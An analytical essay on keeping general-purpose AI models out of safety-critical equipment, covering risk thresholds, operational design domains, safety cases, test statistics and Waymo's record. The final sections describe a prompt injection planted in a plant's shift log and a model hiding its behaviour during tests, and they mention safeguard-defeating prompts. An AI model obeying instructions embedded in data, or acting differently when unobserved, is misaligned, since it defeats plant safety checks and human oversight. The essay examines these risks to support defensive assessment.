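If no general-purpose model can meet the standards for safety-critical equipment, the simplest response is to keep such models away from that equipment. Several developers prohibit such use in their terms. Some critics want governments, armed forces and plant operators to exclude the models in practice, though these critics disagree about how much to exclude.

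Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the fullest argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, which suggested a moratorium on military AI in an earlier post. Carchidi (2026) argues from the unreliability of current models in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the New Lines Institute, an American think tank. Nine agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, give official advice in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explains why Anthropic, the AI developer Amodei runs, refuses to supply its models for fully autonomous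 weapons.

| Position | What it would rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf and Myers West | General-purpose models in defence and safety-critical systems, unless they meet the risk thresholds for that use | Uses outside those systems |
| AI Now Institute | All military uses of AI, until rigorous evidence supports them | Civilian uses |
| Carchidi | Complex learned models that work without constant human supervision where a failure would cause harm | Lower-stakes uses, and research on more dependable designs |
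| CISA and its partners | Language models that make safety decisions for industrial equipment | Business tasks, maintenance planning, advice to operators |
| Amodei | Anthropic's models in weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved | Partially autonomous weapons, intelligence analysis, operational planning |

Mary Cummings, a defence analyst whose work Carchidi summarises, probably takes the strictest view on weapons. She considers generative AI unsuitable for any safety-critical system and would not let it influence the control, activation or supervision of any weapon.

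### Thresholds before tests

Khlaaf and Myers West begin by asking how much risk is acceptable. They take their answer from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. They define risk tolerance as the amount of risk a society will withstand, and a risk threshold as the level above which somebody must act. Engineers can estimate how many people a reactor might kill, but elected bodies and regulators have to decide whether the public should bear that risk. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the everyday risk people already accept. Khlaaf and Myers West give safety integrity levels as another way to express a threshold.

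They next argue that safety can be judged only for a stated use. They compare a general-purpose model to a vehicle. An aviation regulator approves one aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and no regulator approves a "generic" vehicle for every setting. The assessor stopped earlier because the function and conditions were missing. On this view, that is a good reason to withhold approval, but no reason to drop the requirement.

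General capability tests cannot show that a model is fit for safety-critical use. Defence engineers separate verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks that it does its job in its real setting without unacceptable risk. A high score on puzzles does neither for a system that helps to find targets. Those who make this case see a similar weakness in red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs, because without a stated mission the testers don't know which harms matter. They cite press reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, although such models were known to be less accurate in Arabic. Errors also accumulate when one system feeds the next. If three stages are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of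 the time.

They conclude from these steps that defence and safety-critical systems must meet established thresholds, with no exemption for general-purpose models. This would still allow a model that met the threshold for a stated use to go into service.

The argument has two soft spots. One is that Khlaaf and Myers West complain that nobody has agreed on risk thresholds for AI, yet also want models to meet established ones. Both can be true where a threshold belongs to the equipment regardless of the technology inside, as a SIL does. But an assistant that summarises intercepted calls has no obvious predecessor with a threshold to inherit, and they expect that setting new ones may take years or decades. The other is that they don't measure any model against a threshold. Their case that current models fall short rests on reported errors and on the lack of evidence that the models are good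 enough. That satisfies a safety engineer, who expects the supplier to prove the point. It will not satisfy somebody who thinks the critic should have to prove the danger. (They also argue that an arms-race mentality lets technologists usurp democratic decisions, and they criticise how developers use the term "safety case". The engineering argument stands without either point.)

Khlaaf applied this argument to four commercial frontier models when the US Department of Defense awarded contracts to their suppliers. In comments to a trade publication, reposted by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf judged from public information that the models would probably fall short of the thresholds for systems that support critical military work. According to the same account, however, experimental uses and research projects might not need a full risk assessment.

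The moratorium that the AI Now Institute suggested is broader. The institute asks, among other things, whether anyone can validate AI to the level that safety-critical work requires, and whether outsiders can verify it at all while companies keep their training data and methods secret. It sees no evidence that the answer to many of its questions is yes, and takes this as strong support for a moratorium on military uses until there is. As worded, the moratorium would extend even to uses such as predicting demand for spare boots. It also has little to do with whether a model is general-purpose. The systems that prompted it, Lavender and Gospel, are prediction systems that Israel used to select targets, and a narrow system can fail to meet a threshold as easily as a chat model. Khlaaf and Myers West later demanded compliance with thresholds, which is easier to defend because it depends on the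 consequences of failure.

### Performance without guarantees

Carchidi argues from engineering practice and says little about who should set the threshold. A safety-critical component needs a performance guarantee that its outputs will be accurate for the intended use and that the same input will always produce the same output. Carchidi contends that large models have become much more accurate but still lack such guarantees.

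The clearest evidence is a planning test in which a system works out how to stack blocks. Researchers at Arizona State University gave it to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024, which solved 97.8% of the standard problems but only 23.63% of those that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in both sets. In the light-curtain experiment, a plain program also got everything right because somebody could write the rules down.

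Carchidi also collects results on consistency. In one, researchers changed only the character that separated the examples in a prompt, and the score of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model from 2024, varied by 45.6% between the best and worst choice. An operator in a control room would have no reason to suspect that the separator mattered. In another, running the same small models on different clusters of processors changed their scores on a mathematics test by up to 8%.

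Carchidi also quotes a report by the US National Academies, which calls the gap between 95% and 99.99999999% reliability, or between one failure in 20 and one in ten billion, essentially impossible to close with statistical learning alone. Some systems, such as aircraft flight controls, do need extremely low failure rates, but many safety functions don't need that much reliability. A SIL 1 function may fail on up to one demand in ten, and even a SIL 4 function may fail on up to one in 10,000. For the lower levels, the bigger obstacle is still the lack of methods for analysing the model.

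The report's remedy is public funding for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines trained networks with explicit rules that people can inspect. Carchidi recommends $1.5 billion over five years and presents it as a hedge that might not pay off. The report is less convincing in its response to the idea of isolating a model so that its errors cannot spread. Carchidi argues that a model whose outputs are not critical would bring much less benefit, but the model that passed speed settings to a machine behind a separate interlock was still useful.

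### Industrial plants and weapons

The nine agencies, CISA and its partners, write that "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment such as dams and treatment plants. They take this position because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible falsehoods. They define "safety" throughout as functional safety, so their statement applies directly to safety functions like the light curtain.

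The agencies do not object to AI in plants as such. They describe small predictive models running close to the machinery, for example to spot anomalies, while language models typically work on the business network, often with data exported from the plant. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They also warn that the human may be a weak safeguard, because false alarms from AI can distract operators and people who rely on it may lose the skill to run the plant without it.

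This advice is voluntary and comes mostly from cybersecurity agencies, and no safety regulator helped write it. The sentence on language models appears in a list of risks, not among the four headline principles. Still, "almost certainly should not" is unusually firm for a document of this kind.

Anthropic's refusal has a different basis. Amodei writes that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and adds that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist. The statement appeals to no standard or numerical threshold. It also treats the problem as temporary, since fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, and Anthropic offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable. The department did not accept. (The company's other refusal, of mass domestic surveillance, rests mainly on democratic values.)

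The exclusion is narrow, as later events show. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven targeting platform to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Anthropic's exclusion would still permit this use if a human approved each strike. But Khlaaf and Myers West list target acquisition among the mission-critical tasks for which general tests prove nothing.

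How much the human contributes depends on the time available. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, although many reviewers can share the work. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine that found reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions in Gaza. The Israeli military disputes parts of that account. If reviewers work that fast, a partially autonomous system may be hard to distinguish from a fully autonomous one.

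### Nobody certifies people either

In February 2025, safety engineers discussed AI on the System Safety mailing list under the title *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*. Chambers (2025) described AI as an inflection point for 50 years of safety work. Chambers also put an old objection bluntly, complaining that no prescribed measure exists for the safety integrity of a language model, that even its creators don't understand its behaviour, and that nobody should want one steering a car towards oncoming traffic. Jones (2025) answered each complaint with "The same can be said about humans."

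Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the safety threshold. They argue that safety concerns the failures that arise while a system tries to do its job, and that AI fails differently from humans and less predictably. The classic safety methods were also developed for equipment such as reactors, where human labour was never an alternative to compare against.

The case for keeping general-purpose models out of safety-critical use has some merit. A driving examiner can infer a lot from forty minutes on the road because human abilities tend to go together in familiar ways, and a person who handles a roundabout well is unlikely to mistake a white lorry for the sky. An examiner could infer much less about a model from the same test. A fault in a widely used model can also appear in every plant that runs it, whereas a tired operator makes a mistake in only one.

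Human operators have no certificate, but this doesn't help a developer who wants a model to perform a safety function. In process plants, engineers usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk by no more than a factor of ten, the bottom of the SIL 1 range. They would give about as little credit to a model that merely matched the operator.

The objection is much stronger where a person already does the job, as in driving or diagnosis. If a model would cause fewer deaths than the people it replaces, rejecting it because its failures are unfamiliar seems perverse. Kane and Chaudhry take the more workable position that human performance should be the minimum. They say that a model with no demonstrated accuracy against human analysts "has no business in a targeting cell". In the most recent public figures, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and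 analysts 84%. Recognising objects is a different task, though, from ranking targets with a language model.

Jones adds that established engineering rules may also lack evidence, and cites a book on traffic engineering full of rules with no research behind them. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats compliance as proof of safety, but it isn't a reason to trust a model that complies with even less.

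### The cost of waiting

Keeping a useful system out of service can also kill people. Suppose a diagnostic tool would prevent 500 deaths a year and cause 100. Each year of delay would result in 400 more deaths. If the tool would instead cause 700 deaths a year, each year of delay would save 200 lives. To argue for deploying such a tool sooner, one therefore needs a decent estimate of both numbers.

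Medicine offers one of the better measured cases. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. The system was right in 83% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 80% of a separate set of emergency cases (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Doctors were right in 22% of the 304 journal cases without reference materials, 36% with them, and 47% of the emergency cases, according to a Korean news report (박, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, 2026).

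If these large differences carried over to real patients whom a generalist would otherwise diagnose alone, withholding the system would be hard to justify. But the simulation, as EconoTimes notes, did not establish patient outcomes. A correct diagnosis helps only if it comes in time and leads to a treatment that works. The harm from a wrong one can range from a wasted afternoon to the patient's death, but a percentage of correct answers counts all errors equally.

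Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that the doctors in the comparison were generalists working individually, and that it left out the specialists or teams who would normally handle such cases. The journal's cases are also selected for difficulty, whereas a clinic sees mostly common complaints, and a system primed for rare diseases may send healthy people there for tests. Microsoft reports lower estimated testing costs, but that estimate also comes from the simulation. Testing the system by itself also doesn't show what happens when a busy doctor has to decide whether to believe its advice. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should answer some of these questions.

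In principle, the critics have a good reply to the concern about lives lost by waiting. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a threshold as a trade-off between risk and benefit that society accepts, so those lives belong in the decision about where to set it. A regulator could reasonably accept more risk from a tool for patients with no specialist nearby. This can also happen quite quickly in medicine, because products are already approved by intended purpose and one built on a language model has been certified.

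In practice the reply is weaker for fields that would have to start from nothing. If setting a threshold takes decades, telling people that their losses will count in the decision is little comfort. Critics can fairly answer that deploying too early also harms people. Carchidi cites self-driving cars, where Cummings argues that state agencies have let the public bear the risk of testing an immature technology. Carchidi also raises the possibility that people die in early deployments without the technology ever becoming reliable. Neither side has data to settle the question across all safety-critical uses, and one answer seems unlikely to fit both a rural clinic and a chemical plant.

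### Progress since 2025

Much of the evidence that models are unreliable is old for this field. The planning scores come from a 2024 model, and the newest formatting study in Carchidi's report dates from October 2025. Models have since become far more capable, so those numbers shouldn't be quoted as if they described current models. In the medical study, for example, Microsoft tried its system with models from several companies, and Сизов reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

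Carchidi considers the objection that current trends will eventually lead to safety-critical standards, but mostly argues for hedging, on the grounds that funding research on hybrid systems would not take much away from machine learning. The claim elsewhere in the report that current research shows no sign of moving towards guarantees is more relevant to the objection, but new results could more easily refute it.

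Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is less vulnerable because it contains no particular failure rate. Better models are more likely to pass an assessment for a stated use, but somebody still has to carry it out. Rapid progress makes assessment harder in one respect, because each new version needs fresh evidence. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon now requires adoption of frontier models within 30 days of release, after cutting the staff of its operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025. They know of no public measurement of Maven's accuracy since 2024. Without one, nobody outside the programme can tell from the old figure, or from progress elsewhere, whether the gap between Maven and human analysts has closed or reversed.

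A bolder form of the objection is that progress will make the standards obsolete. In July 2025 Chambers, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, wrote that language models were inexorably replacing conventional code in safety-critical systems, and feared that existing safety frameworks were becoming irrelevant. Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, replied that this did not resemble the industries he knew. Standards have governed safety-critical software in aircraft, cars and process plants for decades, and he saw no sign that this would change. Nobody he knew who was working on the third edition of IEC 61508 saw any way for a deep neural network to meet its software requirements. Many of them were instead drafting TS 22440, which covers how to use such networks enclosed by other components.

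Ladkin also gave a quick "no" to the question of whether code developed by a language model could satisfy the standards, since IEC 61508 has more than 50 documentation requirements for software. That seems right if the model does the whole job, but it is less clear if engineers check the model's draft and write the documentation themselves.

Greater capability alone would not move a model out of class III, the technology class for which nobody can identify adequate assurance methods. A model could be right far more often while engineers still could not explain why it would be right next time. Progress in analysis and testing would change the class, but it may not keep pace with capability. The positions of Anthropic and the nine agencies depend more directly on reliability, so they should soften as models improve. Amodei's position would not disappear, because the demand for oversight of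 autonomous weapons would remain.

### Why the argument stops short of a general ban

None of these critics calls for a ban on all deployment of general-purpose models, and their arguments don't require one. Khlaaf and Myers West argue from harm in a particular use, so their reasoning doesn't apply to the housing-office chatbot, which performs no safety function. Their demand would amount to a total ban only if every use needed the assurance of a safety-critical one. Khlaaf's 2023 proposal to assess a model within a stated operating domain assumes instead that some uses could pass. Carchidi says outright that the failures do not make the models useless. The AI Now Institute's moratorium comes closest to a general ban, but it covers only the armed forces. People who want to halt the release of new frontier models altogether usually argue from the risk of catastrophe rather than the lack of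 certification.

The boundary of the critics' position is hard to draw. A water company that connects a model to its pumps has chosen a safety-critical use, and the agencies' advice is meant for such companies. But someone at home may ask a chat model whether chest pain can wait until Monday. A wrong answer could kill that person, even though no engineer designed that use and no buyer approved it. Excluding models from plants and weapons would not affect that conversation, and an assessment that requires a stated use could not begin, because the developer never stated one.

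## Restricting a model to a stated use and testing it there

The developer of a chat model doesn't state a particular use for it, but a company that buys access to the model can state one. Suppose a chemical plant keeps a shift log, in which operators type short notes for the crew taking over. Most entries are routine, but a few describe something that somebody should check before work continues, such as "P-204 seal weeping again, wiped it down, left running". The plant wants a language model to read every entry and flag those that need a safety check. This stated use gives an assessor three things that the chat model alone doesn't: a function, a failure to look for (an entry that needed a check and got no flag) and a site with known hazards.

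### An operational design domain for AI

In 2023 Khlaaf proposed that AI systems in general should have a written operational design domain (ODD), as self-driving cars do. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or a storm, and nobody can tell that it has crossed its limits unless someone has stated them. General-purpose models have no stated limits, and Khlaaf thinks this has made their risks intractable to evaluate because they have too many applications.

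The proposal relies on a comparison with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design, never a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf and Myers West later used this comparison to argue for withholding approval, but in 2023 it had a more constructive purpose. Khlaaf called it unproductive to presume that engineers must evaluate a general model for every conceivable task before they can assess it for one. If that is right, people who demand certification need not ask anyone to certify a model for every use at once, so the impossibility of doing that is no objection to their demand.

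The comparison with aviation is a good reason to assess one use at a time, but it isn't evidence that a language model would pass. An aircraft's designers know what it is for and can analyse it part by part, whereas the plant gives its model a purpose after someone else has built it.

Khlaaf's ODD for AI has five categories, which can be filled in for the shift log:

| Category | What it records | Shift-log model |
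|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field in which people use the system | Flagging log entries at one chemical plant |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people whose data the system handles and anyone meant to catch its errors | Operators who write entries; the supervisor who gets the flags |
| Vector | The parts and interfaces through which harm can arise or spread | The log software, the prompt, the hosted model |
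| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race and others | Operators who write in a second language |
| Assets | Data, equipment, people and money at stake | The plant, its staff and its records |

Assessors work through the combinations and write down the hazards they find. They rate each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf's template gives the example of a skin-cancer classifier whose training data underrepresented some groups of patients. The classifier may call a cancer on darker skin benign, a hazard the template rates 2B (critical and probable). Engineers then add a mitigation, rate the hazard again and repeat. The method prompts people to look for hazards they might otherwise miss. A plant engineer would think of leaking seals unprompted, but perhaps not of the model treating a colleague's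 message as routine because it misread their English.

The categories are too coarse to test against. "Safety-Critical and Infrastructure" is one of 17 sample fields, and it would cover the shift log, a railway signal and a dam. Khlaaf invites users to add finer subcategories, and the plant would need one limited to entries from three named production units, typed in English by trained operators, under 150 words long, and read by one frozen version of the model with one fixed prompt. The proposal also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard, which Khlaaf calls an open problem for AI, so an assessor could fill in the whole template and still be guessing at the letters.

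Each intended use needs its own risk assessment, even when the model is the same. If the plant later wants the model to draft work permits as well, it has to do a new assessment, because the same mistake has different consequences. Missing a detail in the log delays a check, while missing it in a permit could send somebody into a tank that still holds solvent. The company that wants a safety-critical use is responsible for assessing it. The developer therefore doesn't have to assess all of its customers' uses, which would be ruinous if there were a million of them.

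### A safety case for the whole system

Besides listing hazards, the plant needs an argument that it has controlled them. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such an argument for an AI system, including one that relies on a frontier model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The authors work at the University of York, which has long worked on safety cases.

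Their argument has three layers. The first is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. The second is about the whole system. It must cover what happens both inside and outside the stated operating conditions, and it turns hazards into safety requirements. The third is about the model itself and includes two kinds of argument. One concerns the model's fitness for a specific purpose, with evidence about data, training and tests. The other concerns a general-purpose model's dangerous capabilities and the controls on them. A company that adapts a frontier model to one job may need both, and the structure allows them to be linked.

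One of the paper's examples shows how a requirement travels down the layers. A satellite carries a neural network that looks for wildfires and alerts a ground station. Habli and colleagues give two hazards: the emergency services miss a fire, or they go to a fire that doesn't exist and are unavailable for a real one. Four requirements follow:

- The system locates a fire to within 200 metres.
- It alerts the services within three hours of the fire starting.
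- It identifies 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures.
- It raises no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

Anyone can check whether the system achieves 95%, even if they think that figure is too low. The network in this example is narrow, but a frontier model that examined the same images on the ground would face the same four requirements, because they depend on the fires and the emergency services, not on how the detector works.

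The supporting evidence would be harder to get. A system that learned to recommend sepsis treatment made large, sudden changes to the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, against 3% for clinicians. The researchers changed the system's inputs, added a penalty for such jumps to its training objective and retrained it, which reduced the figure to 8%. A hospital that rents a frontier model cannot change its training this way. It can rewrite the prompt, supply examples or, if the developer allows it, pay for some further training, and then test whether the sudden dose changes become less frequent.

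Only one example in the paper concerns a frontier model. It reports that the British and American AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and that prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards got it to help with harmful requests. The example doesn't connect this result to a particular system with hazards and numerical requirements, so it doesn't give a plant a finished safety case to copy. The paper calls urgently for case studies. It also concedes that critics see little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating, and that the review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 found that a safety case can become mere paperwork.

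### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the plant's safety case requires the model to miss fewer than one in 100 of the entries that need a check. If the true chance of a miss is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of getting through *n* tests without a miss is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The plant wants a clean result to be unlikely if the model is really that bad, so it picks *n* to make this chance 5% or less:

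(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, about 3/*p* tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*.

| Failure probability to rule out | SIL with this upper limit, for a function that acts on demand | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 | 473 |
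| 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

These are surprisingly manageable numbers, at least in the upper rows. The plant needs 299 successes in a row, or 472 out of 473.

The plant has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. If it runs 299 tests, sees one miss and only then extends the run to 473, a model that misses exactly one entry in 100 has almost an 8% chance of passing, because it has had two chances to pass. If the plant rewrites the prompt to fix the miss, it has a different system and must restart the count. If it tries 20 prompts that each miss one entry in 100, each on a fresh set of 299 tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have no misses by luck.

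For a function that works continuously, such as holding a motor below a set speed, the target is a failure rate per hour, and the testing time needed quickly becomes impractical. Showing that the rate is below 10^-8 per hour, the upper limit for SIL 4, takes about 300 million hours of operation without a failure. That would take one machine 34,000 years, or a thousand identical machines 34 years. Even SIL 1, with a limit of 10^-5 per hour, would require 34 machines to run for a year without a failure.

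Car makers face this problem too. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper uses the term "Approval Trap" for the plan of building the car first and proving it safe by driving alone. Its alternative is to test components separately and calculate from the results how often the whole system fails. In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the camera, lidar and radar miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. The paper calculates from these results that the combined system fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. Reaching that estimate by testing the car as a sealed box would take around 100,000 successful stops.

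The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If thick fog blinded all three in one encounter in 10,000, the true failure rate would be about ten times the calculated one. Three language models reading the same log are less likely to fail independently than three kinds of sensor, since they were probably trained on much of the same text and may misread the same abbreviation.

Collecting the plant's 299 tests takes a lot of work because only entries that need a check count towards the total. If one entry in 50 does, engineers have to read about 15,000 entries to find them, which at 40 entries a day is just over a year of logs. They have to decide which entries needed a check without seeing the model's answers. If they and the model both overlook an entry, it will never be counted as a miss. They also need a separate limit on false flags, as the wildfire system had, because a model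 that flagged every entry would have no misses.

The 299 entries also have to be a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in service. Nobody can draw a random sample from everything that people might type into a chat model, so the formula can't be applied without an ODD. If a developer ran a model through 30,000 benchmark questions without an error, the result would be evidence only about questions of that kind and wouldn't help the plant.

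### When the count stops being true

The formula assumes that tests are independent, but log entries often aren't. One leaking seal can produce ten entries in a week, in nearly the same words. If the 299 entries come from only 30 or so separate faults, and the model gets all the entries about a fault either right or wrong, the plant has only about 30 independent tests. These support a limit of only one in ten instead of one in 100. The plant can fix this by counting faults instead of entries, though the sample will then take longer to collect.

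A random sample also gives the plant very little evidence about how the model handles entries deliberately worded to avoid a flag. A contractor who doesn't want to stop a job might learn that "as discussed with supervisor" tends to prevent a flag. The model could pass 299 ordinary entries and fail on that phrase every time, so its failure rate in service would depend on how often the contractor used it.

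Ordinary change has the same effect without any bad intent. Suppose the plant opens a fourth production unit, which writes 5% of the entries that need a check. If the model misses one in five of these because the crew there uses different abbreviations, those misses alone use up the whole allowance of one in 100. Operators who know that a model reads the log might also start to write for it, or stop telephoning the next shift because they trust the flags. An ODD at least makes such changes visible, since the fourth unit wasn't on the list. Cars can often measure whether they are still inside their domain, for example by detecting snow, but it is less obvious how to detect that the English in a log has changed.

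If the developer replaces the hosted model, the 299 results apply only to the old one. The plant also should not assume that a repair has fixed a fault until it has tested the repair. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, issued a software update and recalled 3,067 vehicles to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the violations continued and that the American road-safety regulator is investigating.

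Even if none of this happens and the model passes fairly, it still would not meet IEC 61508, for reasons that have little to do with sample size. First, a SIL applies to the whole function, which here includes the supervisor who has to act on the flag. If the model misses one entry in 100, which is the basis for its "SIL 2" number, and the supervisor fails to respond to one flag in ten, the two together fail about 11% of the time, which falls just short of SIL 1.

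A measured failure rate also doesn't replace the rigorous development that the standard requires. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that testing alone is insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks. For critical systems, engineers also need a thorough understanding of how the system works inside, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present. Werling and colleagues find a related mismatch in the car standard, ISO 26262, which expects engineers to resolve every error they identify, although a perception system will always have a few errors left. The shift-log model will too, and when it misses test 212, nobody can trace the miss to a line of code.

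For the shift log, a good number from testing may well be worth more than a tidy process that produces no number. If the supervisor goes on reading the log as before and the model is a second reader, a problem the model fails to flag leaves the plant about where it was, provided the supervisor doesn't start to skim. This is close to an everyday risk, and 299 honestly run tests seem like decent grounds for trying it, but they would be poor grounds for letting the model replace the supervisor.

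### Waymo's stated domain

Waymo's driving system is probably the best real example of a foundation model working inside a stated ODD. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system built around a large model with two parts that interpret the scene. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The other is a vision-language model, which handles images and text together and is meant for unusual situations. Waymo trained it using Google's general-purpose Gemini and then tuned it on its own driving data. If a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane is clear, the geometry suggests driving past, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

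The large model is too big to run in a car. Waymo uses it to train smaller "student" models, which drive the car. Separate software in the car checks the paths the student models propose.

California's regulations require a written ODD, and Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) sets a broad one. It covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks within a mapped area, at all speed limits, at any hour, in rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has widely built up on the road. If a car meets conditions outside these limits, it is designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", in which it poses as little danger as possible.

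Waymo has a safety case and has published the criteria behind it. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) quotes the company on twelve criteria for an "absence of unreasonable risk", which cover stated requirements, performance in the places where the cars will drive, known risks, and monitoring for new ones. The company also says the industry has no consensus on how to make such a case. Waymo's safety case falls far short of a SIL, but it is an argument with evidence about one use in one set of conditions, which is what Khlaaf and the York group ask for.

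Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026 and had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from the human benchmark. The cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The figures are the company's own, but the crash counts come from reports it must file with the federal regulator, outsiders can download the data, and the method has been peer reviewed. The comparison is imperfect because police records miss many human crashes, and the benchmark for crashes with any injury relies on a national estimate to correct for this.

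Human drivers in these areas have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so by the same arithmetic as for the shift log, about 14 million miles without one would be enough to show a rate lower than theirs. Waymo has driven far more than that. But at an average of 20 miles an hour, 271 million miles is roughly 14 million hours, less than a twentieth of what would be needed to show a rate below 10^-8 failures per hour, even if nothing had gone wrong. The miles also span several years of software changes, so they don't all belong to one version.

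An average can also hide poor performance in one part of the ODD. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, though the stated ODD included them. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that the department cited repeated intrusions despite corrective action. Waymo replied that the incidents at that site involved no injuries or collisions. It then paused freeway rides in all its markets. This was its second halt to freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes how the company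 recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles later that month over closed freeway lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

The cars were inside their ODD when they drove into the roadworks, probably because the ODD was too broad for the evidence. "Freeways" includes both empty lanes at noon and a row of cones at two in the morning, and a random sample of miles contains very little of the second. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) argue that the domain of such a vehicle is too large to cover exhaustively, so many of the safety arguments have to be statistical. BMW avoided much of this problem by limiting its traffic-jam system to a much narrower domain. The written ODD was still useful, because it let the department take freeways out of the permit and leave the rest of the service running, which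 it could not have done with a car approved for "driving".

### Abilities that the stated use does not need

A sceptic might object that using a general-purpose model only for the shift log doesn't make it a narrow model. Its intended purpose is narrow, including in the legal sense, but the model itself is unchanged and can still write malware, give medical advice and discuss philosophy.

Some of these abilities are easy to block. If the log software gives the model no other tools and accepts only "flag" or "no flag", it will discard any other output, such as malware or a poem, and record an error. This restriction depends on the interface, so if a manager later lets the model email the maintenance team or close work orders, some of the blocked abilities become usable again. The ODD then needs a new assessment, even though the model hasn't changed.

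A model's other abilities still matter when its output is a single word. A chat model follows instructions, and it may not distinguish the plant's instructions from those in the text it reads. Someone with access to the log could write an entry telling the model to treat the rest of the night's entries as routine. A small classifier trained only to sort log entries might misread that sentence, but it couldn't obey it. This type of failure comes entirely from an ability the plant's operators never wanted, and the 299 tests would reveal it only if they included such an entry.

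Habli and colleagues hold that safety depends on context, but they also consider some general capabilities concerning in any context, such as hiding behaviour during testing or undermining oversight. Hiding behaviour would be especially damaging here, because the formula assumes that the model acts in service as it does in tests. A model that could tell the two apart, and had some reason to act differently, could pass any number of tests. A model seems unlikely to have such a reason when the task concerns leaking seals. The plant can reduce the concern further by testing with real entries through the live log software, with the flags hidden from the crew, so that a test looks the same to the model as a normal night's work. That deals with a model that recognises tests by their appearance, but perhaps not with one that reacts to a rare input missing from the test sample.

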